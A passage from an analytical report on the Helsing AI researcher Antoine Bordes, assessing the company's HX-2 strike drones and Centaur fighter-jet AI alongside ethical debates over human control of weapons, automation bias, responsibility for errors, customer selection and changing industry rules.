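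The trial in Portugal was closer to combat conditions than most trials. According to Helsing, it lasted three weeks and included moving targets and complete jamming of satellite navigation. But jamming satellite navigation does not cut the radio link between pilot and drone, the weak point in Bloomberg's account.

Even a mature weapon may fail often at the front. Ukraine's general staff said its forces had stopped 7,225 of the 7,947 Lancet and Molniya strike drones that Russia sent in one week, according to hartpunkt's *Abschussquote von Loitering Munition* (2026). At most 9% would then have reached a target. Both sides have reasons to inflate such numbers, and many of the Russian drones are cheap, so the HX-2 can't be judged directly against this figure, but it suggests that 36% may not be a poor result in this war. More worryingly, most of the HX-2 losses in the Ukrainian data were due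 to technical faults, which would have occurred even without an enemy.

### Evidence since the summer of 2026

According to Rozouvan, a defence-industry source told Janes in October that Ukraine had flown thousands of HX-2 missions since October 2025. Helsing gave a "low double-digit" count early in 2026, so nearly all of those missions must have come later. The drone's wider use has some support from the Russian side, where sources complained in March of HX-2 strikes on repair crews behind the front, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia complains German AI-powered HX-2 drones are now hunting targets*.

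With 1,000 missions, the confidence interval would be only about three percentage points either side of the measured hit rate. But no hit rate for these flights has been published. Helsing did not answer when DW asked for the current rate in late April. 24 Канал's *Альтернатива Starlink или маркетинговый ход* (2026) reports that analysts at the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express said the claims reported by Janes are hard to check independently.

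The same industry source said that Ukrainian units value the HX-2 near Donetsk because it does not need Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, which Russia jams there. 24 Канал reported that SpaceX, an American company, has also limited Starlink terminals to speeds of about 160 km/h. President Zelensky complained that this stopped Ukraine's fast interceptor drones from working. A drone with its own radio link avoids the limit. The limit supports Bordes' warning about dependence better than the examples in his 2026 talk do, because a foreign supplier constrained weapons in the middle of a war.

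Helsing's part in the war is still modest. Ukraine launched more than 10,000 Hornets, an American strike drone, in the summer of 2026 alone, which is as many drones as Helsing's two original orders combined.

Most likely, the HX-2 was not ready for the front in 2025 and has improved since. How much it has improved is uncertain, because the good numbers from 2026 come from exercises.

### Germany's own order

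Germany signed test contracts for strike drones in April 2025 and then made a larger purchase. According to ECCI, the defence ministry planned to pay Helsing €267.7 million for 4,350 HX-2s, simulators and training equipment, with an option on up to 20,000 more drones. Parliament voted on the purchase in February 2026. A second German company, Stark, also won a contract, partly so that the army would not rely on one supplier.

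The plan works out at about €61,500 per drone, including accessories. Each hit would cost about €70,000 at the hit rate from Lithuania and about €172,000 at the rate from the 14 Ukrainian missions. These figures are rough because a crew can sometimes reuse a drone that failed to launch, but the gap between them shows why reliability matters so much to a strategy based on large numbers of cheap weapons.

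The HX-2 passed live-fire trials in Germany in November 2026, according to *German attack drones pass live-fire tests, with first deliveries planned this year* (Höller, 2026). The trials covered the last part of an attack, from the approach to the effect of the warhead. The procurement office did not disclose the number of shots or the hit rate. The drone still has to complete qualification, but the office planned first deliveries before the end of the year. The army wants to start equipping its brigade in Lithuania in 2027. The head of the German army watched Helsing's drones hit tanks at a Lithuanian range, according to *German army chief watches drones from Helsing company that supplies weapons* (Mukhina, 2026).

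### Centaur in the Gripen

Helsing's best-known work in the air is Centaur. Saab flew it in a Gripen E three times, starting on 28 May 2025, with a safety pilot aboard. On 3 June it flew against a crewed Gripen D, according to European Security & Defence's *Saab flies Gripen E with AI* (2025). The flights simulated combat beyond visual range, in which pilots use radar and long-range missiles against aircraft they cannot see. Centaur received the mission plan, rules of engagement and sensor data, and steered the aircraft. It then cued the pilot to fire, according to ASDNews' *Saab Achieves AI Milestone With Gripen E* (2025).

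Centaur learned by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves through trial and error. It trained by fighting copies of itself in simulation. Bordes estimated that the version in the June flights had the equivalent of 50 years of a pilot's experience, gained in a few hours. That figure measures the amount of simulated flying, not how good Centaur became, which also depends on how closely the simulator resembles a real fight.

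The trials showed that Saab could quickly put a learning-based agent into a standard fighter and let it manoeuvre the aircraft in flight. This is a real achievement, because programs trained in simulation often do badly outside it. Helsing's announcement quoted Bordes as saying that Centaur "already offers human-level capabilities" in controlling aircraft during complex missions. Three flights cannot establish that, regardless of who won them. Establishing it would take many engagements against different pilots, with jamming and failing sensors, and published results. The flights also did not test Centaur in a war or without a person in the cockpit.

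### What can be traced to Bordes?

Centaur can be credited at least partly to Bordes. He led Helsing's AI staff when it flew, explained its training to reporters, and later took it into Area 9. Saab's engineers did much of the work of fitting it into the Gripen.

His connection with the drones is looser. He was vice-president for AI while Helsing developed both drone models, so people under him probably worked on target recognition and tracking. But Brünjes was the main person explaining the drones to the press, and the public accounts do not credit particular functions to Bordes' teams. The known failures are also weak evidence about his work. Other engineers are responsible for catapults, motors and video links. The limits in target acquisition are the most likely to involve AI, though a poor camera could cause those too.

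## What do critics say about AI researchers working on weapons, and how do Bordes and Helsing answer?

Hardly anyone seems to have criticised Bordes by name in print. The student at École Polytechnique who raised the fear of being on the wrong side of history came closest. Other critics criticise Helsing, its backer Daniel Ek or the technology industry in general, and their objections apply to Bordes because of the job he chose.

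### Should AI researchers refuse to work on weapons?

In 2018 more than 4,000 Google employees signed a letter asking the company to leave Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to pick out people and vehicles in drone footage. They wrote that Google "should not be in the business of war". Google let the contract expire and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. The protest changed what Google did for several years, but the military still got the software because the Pentagon continued Maven with other companies, including Palantir.

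AI researchers had made a narrower demand three years earlier. The Future of Life Institute's *Autonomous Weapons Open Letter* (2015), which now has 34,378 signatures, called for a ban on "offensive autonomous weapons beyond meaningful human control". The signatories feared that because such weapons need no rare materials, they would become cheap enough for every major military to mass-produce and would then reach terrorists and dictators. They compared AI researchers with chemists, who mostly stay away from chemical weapons, and worried that a few people building AI weapons could turn the public against the field.

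Portside's *Autonomous Weapons*, a reprint with a partial list of signatories, names one person from FAIR, its then director Yann LeCun. Bordes is not listed, but he may have signed too, because the list includes only a dozen of the 2,274 researchers who had signed by then.

Signing the letter would not necessarily have ruled out a job at Helsing. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley computer scientist who signed it, said that a person could sign and still build AI weapons to defend their country (Communications of the ACM, 2015). The letter also exempts remotely piloted drones if humans make all the targeting decisions. The HX-2 is a borderline case because its software can propose a target for the pilot to confirm.

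The fear of cheap mass production applies more directly to Helsing. BNN Bloomberg's *AI startup Helsing is now making attack drones for Europe* (2024) reports that when the company entered the drone business, it aimed to make tens of thousands of HX-2s a year and sell them for less than comparable weapons. Helsing can require a pilot's approval in its own drones, but not in those made by others who copy the idea.

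*Helsing*, a company profile for investors (Xu, 2025), recounts that Reil answered the Google protest by asking who will do this work if the best engineers won't. He has a point, since a worse engineer might build a drone that more often mistakes a civilian van for an army truck. But he assumes that somebody will build the weapon regardless. Someone who thinks it should not exist has no duty to make a good one, and Reil's reasoning could excuse almost any job.

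Bordes answered the student with the saying "If you're not at the table, you're on the menu," referring to Europe's place among other powers. This is a good reply to a general refusal, because if every European researcher refused, Europe would have to rely on people elsewhere who had not. It is less helpful to an individual student, because Europe needs some engineers to work on defence but not all of them, and this one might do more good in medicine.

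Arthur Mensch, the head of Helsing's partner Mistral, gave much the same answer in May 2026 to Pope Leo XIV's call for international regulation of AI in warfare. He said that Europe's adversaries were using AI and that "we do need to have our own capabilities", according to Reuters' *Mistral defends AI use in warfare, rebuts Pope criticism* (2026). This doesn't answer the Pope's proposal, since a country can arm itself while negotiating limits.

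Some positions fall between refusing all defence work and accepting all of it. *AI for security and defence*, from the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence (DFKI), says the centre takes on defence projects after an ethical review but excludes lethal autonomous weapons. Bordes' stated rule is closer to DFKI's policy than to what Google's employees wanted.

Staying at Meta would not have kept Bordes' work away from armies either, and at Helsing he at least knows who the customers are. In November 2024 Meta opened its Llama language models to US defence agencies and their contractors. More generally, AI weapons use models that researchers first developed for civilian purposes, according to *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025).

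### Will people keep control of the weapons?

In Morgan Meaker's Wired article *A Battlefield AI Company Says It's One of the Good Guys* (2023), two American security scholars, Herbert Lin of Stanford University and Ben Jensen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, warned that human control would erode. The article is still one of the few in which outside experts assess Helsing's ethical claims.

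Human control can erode even when a person is formally in the loop, because people tend to stop checking a machine that is usually reliable, a habit known as automation bias. Helsing acknowledges the problem in the ethics statement on its website. It says that how well a person scrutinises AI depends on their mental workload and fatigue, the design of the interface and how reliable they think the AI is. The last factor is awkward for Helsing because improving its software could weaken that scrutiny. A pilot who has seen 200 correct suggestions will probably look less carefully at the next one.

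Helsing's main safeguard is that a person must approve each attack. Brünjes said he had seen targets near the Ukrainian front that were close to kindergartens and civilian traffic, and that a human should decide in such places. According to Resilience Media, he also said that a drone that loses contact aborts its attack, returns to the last point where it had a connection and waits for a new decision. According to other accounts, the HX-2 can complete an approved attack without a connection. Helsing may have changed the software, or the drone may turn back only if it loses contact before the attack is approved. The difference matters because a pilot cannot call off a drone that continues without a connection, even if a bus drives into view.

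Bordes also told the students that engineers can design interfaces that enforce limits and require several military experts to approve a decision. Suppose each expert misses 20% of wrongly identified targets. If three experts judge independently and any one can veto the attack, all three will miss only 0.8% of the errors (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). But if they watch the same blurred video with the same software label, they will often make the same mistake, and the figure could stay close to 20%. To judge independently, they would need different information, or at least a first look without the label.

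They would also need time to discuss the target. An HX-2 at top speed covers about 600 metres in ten seconds, and the crew may lose the link during the discussion. Bordes said that engineers can create such interfaces, but he did not say that Helsing's drones have one. In the crew that DW's reporter visited near Pokrovsk, a single pilot confirmed the target.

Bordes also claims, more ambitiously, that AI improves military decisions. "Paradoxically, putting more AI into defense situations creates more ethical outcomes," he said in Dubai in 2025, as Prickett reported. He argued that without AI, people cannot interpret all the data in time and have to make partial or late decisions. This is plausible for a pilot sorting radar signals, but an army may use the time it saves to attack more targets instead of checking each one for longer. Bordes gave no evidence about which happens.

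In the same talk, Bordes cited the Patriot air-defence system as automation that militaries already accept. It intercepts missiles automatically because people cannot analyse the data quickly enough, and he called such automation "robustly tested and documented". But in 2003 Patriot batteries in Iraq shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen, and a US Defense Science Board review later found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The need for speed could also justify automatic fire in a dogfight or a drone attack, so Bordes needs another principle to explain why people must decide in those cases. Perhaps it is that strike drones are meant to hit people rather than missiles.

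War creates pressure to remove the person altogether. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Fully autonomous drones have killed human soldiers for the first time* (2026) reports that a senior figure in Ukraine's defence industry told New Scientist about a test two years earlier of drones set to destroy anything in a given area. Nothing connects Helsing with that test. But Brünjes has left open an exception for a full-scale war, so the company's present rule is not a permanent commitment.

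Helsing may not be able to keep the rule that firing "must remain in human hands" in any case. Its ethics statement promises to give "sovereign democracies control over the ethical decisions and trade-offs involved". A state that can change its military software without anyone's permission can also remove the step in which a person approves an attack. Bordes is therefore less able to guarantee that step as customers gain more control over the software.

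### Does Helsing now make autonomous weapons?

Reil said in 2023 that Helsing did not make autonomous weapons, but at the time it made no weapons at all. It now sells strike drones and is developing the CA-1 Europa, which it calls an "autonomous multirole jet", according to Janes. Helsing's release *Europe’s tech leaders join forces for sovereign control of drone swarms* (2025) also announces work on swarms of drones that communicate and coordinate during a mission, and describes them as the "next step in battlefield autonomy".

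Scherf repeated the denial while the Bundestag was considering the HX-2 order. "We do not build autonomous killer machines," he said, according to osna.fm's *Helsing Founder Demands a Fully European Defense for NATO's Eastern Flank*. He added that no machine decides on its own, and that the AI simply saves soldiers from going through footage image by image.

That description fits a reconnaissance program, but Centaur steers a fighter and the HX-2 flies itself to its target. Both make decisions, though not the decision to use force, and Scherf appears to be right on that narrower point. The HX-2 as Helsing supplies it to Ukraine is not an autonomous weapon in the usual sense, because a pilot approves each target. Because states have not agreed on a legal definition (Le Monde, 2026), Helsing can keep making this claim as its products change.

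Drone swarms will make it harder for people to keep meaningful control over attacks. If one operator supervised 20 drones and each proposed a target every minute, the operator would have three seconds for each decision. The operator would still approve every attack, but probably without properly examining the targets.

### Which democracies will Helsing sell to?

Helsing has pledged to sell only to democracies. In 2023, Wired asked Reil and Scherf about Poland and Hungary, EU members whose governments had long been in dispute with Brussels over the independence of their courts, and got no answer.

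According to Xu, the company first tried using the Democracy Index, a yearly ranking by the Economist Intelligence Unit, and the founders have the final say on customers. The index was not enough because a cut-off that excluded Hungary would also exclude Ukraine, where Helsing's drones are in use. The 2024 edition rated Hungary, Poland and the United States as "flawed" democracies, along with France, one of the three countries that Bordes told the students Helsing trusts. It put Ukraine lower, among the "hybrid regimes".

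There is a good case for arming Ukraine despite its score, because it is defending itself against an invasion. But the pledge does not take a buyer's situation into account, only its system of government. Helsing says it has quantitative and qualitative guidelines for choosing customers and that its internal process must be "transparent and standardised". Its ethics statement does not give the criteria or an example of a country the company has turned down. Bordes gave neither when he said in 2026, according to École Polytechnique, that "we reserve the right internally to choose the countries we wish to work with".

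So outsiders cannot tell whether Helsing has ever broken its pledge. German law provides a separate check by requiring a federal licence to export weapons of war. The pledge could still be useful if Helsing refused a sale that the German government would allow. It would have little effect if a customer stopped being a democracy after delivery, unless the drones needed updates that Helsing could withhold.

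### Who is responsible for a mistake?

Bordes divides responsibility between those who build a weapon and those who use it. "We are not the decision-makers," he told the students, adding that "everyone is responsible at their own level". In the school's summary, the engineer is responsible for applying the technology and the soldier for strategy on the battlefield.

The philosopher Robert Sparrow argued in "Killer Robots" (2007) that nobody may be responsible when a fully autonomous weapon commits a war crime. Its programmers can say they did not foresee the attack, the commander can say he did not choose the target, and nobody can meaningfully punish the machine. Sobotta's lecture slides on autonomous weapons (2026) list this "responsibility gap", alongside automation bias, as a central concern.

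The gap is smaller with an HX-2, because a pilot has approved the target. But suppose the software labels a farmer's van as a military truck, and the pilot has a few seconds and an unstable picture to check it. The pilot made the decision, but engineers chose the training images, decided how confident the program must be before it shows a label, and designed the screen. Under Bordes' division of responsibility, most of the blame would probably fall on the pilot, who had the least influence over the error. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the impact.

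Bordes accepts that engineers have a duty to build "the most reliable and secure system possible". That could be a demanding standard if someone outside the company could check it. An army would need to know how often the software mistakes civilian vehicles for military ones, and investigators would need a record of what the pilot saw. Helsing says in its ethics statement that the technology should be "understandable, transparent and auditable", but it has not published such error rates.

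Without records, outsiders may not learn whether AI was involved in a strike. After a strike mistakenly hit a school in Iran in 2026, the Pentagon refused to say whether the military had used AI in the targeting, France 24 reported. Bordes is right that the soldier and the engineer have different jobs, but his division works only if an investigator can find out which of them made the mistake. He did not explain how an investigator would do that.

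### Private profit and the Spotify boycotts

Some musicians have objected to Ek investing part of his Spotify fortune in Helsing. When his investment firm led a €100 million round in 2021, some artists called for a boycott of Spotify. Bands including Deerhoof and King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard announced that they were removing their music from the service after he led the €600 million round in June 2025.

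The money came from Ek's investment firm, not from Spotify, so a listener's subscription does not pay for drones directly. The musicians' complaint is still understandable, because their work helped make him rich. Ek told the Financial Times he was convinced the investment was right for Europe. Helsing responded to the boycott by saying its technology was being used only for deterrence in Europe and for Ukraine's defence. This answers people who thought the drones were being used in other wars, but not those who object to profiting from any war.

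Helsing's executives defended private funding at the press day by saying that venture-funded defence companies spend 30–40% on research and development, compared with about 3% at traditional manufacturers that wait for a government contract. If a product fails, investors lose the money rather than taxpayers. But those investors, who valued Helsing at $18 billion by July 2026, expect a return, and they can get one only if governments keep buying weapons. State-owned arms makers want orders too, so private ownership doesn't create this incentive, but it does give wealthy individuals a financial interest in Europe feeling threatened.

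### How companies and governments have changed their rules

In February 2025, Google dropped its 2018 promise not to develop AI for weapons and surveillance. In an interview that week, *AI risks 'disaster' without 'cast-iron guarantees'* (Fichou, 2025), Russell called for "cast-iron guarantees" that AI systems would not cause mass harm to people. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had signed the 2015 letter, but he co-wrote Google's explanation of the change, which argued that democracies should lead in AI. Bordes had said much the same of defence technology when he joined Helsing. OpenAI has also agreed to supply $200 million of AI services to the US armed forces, as UnHerd noted.

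By 2026 the leading companies were arguing with the military about conditions on the use of their models. Anthropic refused to let the US military use its models for mass surveillance of citizens or for fully autonomous weapons without human oversight, according to McGill University's *AI red lines* (2026). The Pentagon then moved to put the company on a national-security blacklist, and Anthropic went to court to stop it. The limit on autonomous weapons is close to Bordes' own rule. The dispute shows that a democratic government may reject such a rule and punish a supplier for insisting on it, a possibility Bordes did not discuss with the students.

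Public opinion has changed less than company policy. A large majority of people around the world oppose lethal autonomous weapons, according to *L'enfer est pavé de bonnes inventions*, an essay by the French AI safety group CeSIA. On 21 November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments meeting in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for these weapons. Experts have two years to write a text, but governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026). The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding agreement, and Russia has resisted binding rules.

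Russia's position gives some support to Bordes' argument that Europe cannot rely on restraint by others. The talks also give Helsing a chance to act on its offer to contribute to international guidelines. A binding rule that a person must approve each attack would change little for Helsing if it has described its current products accurately. But the rule would exclude the exception Brünjes wanted to keep for a full-scale war.
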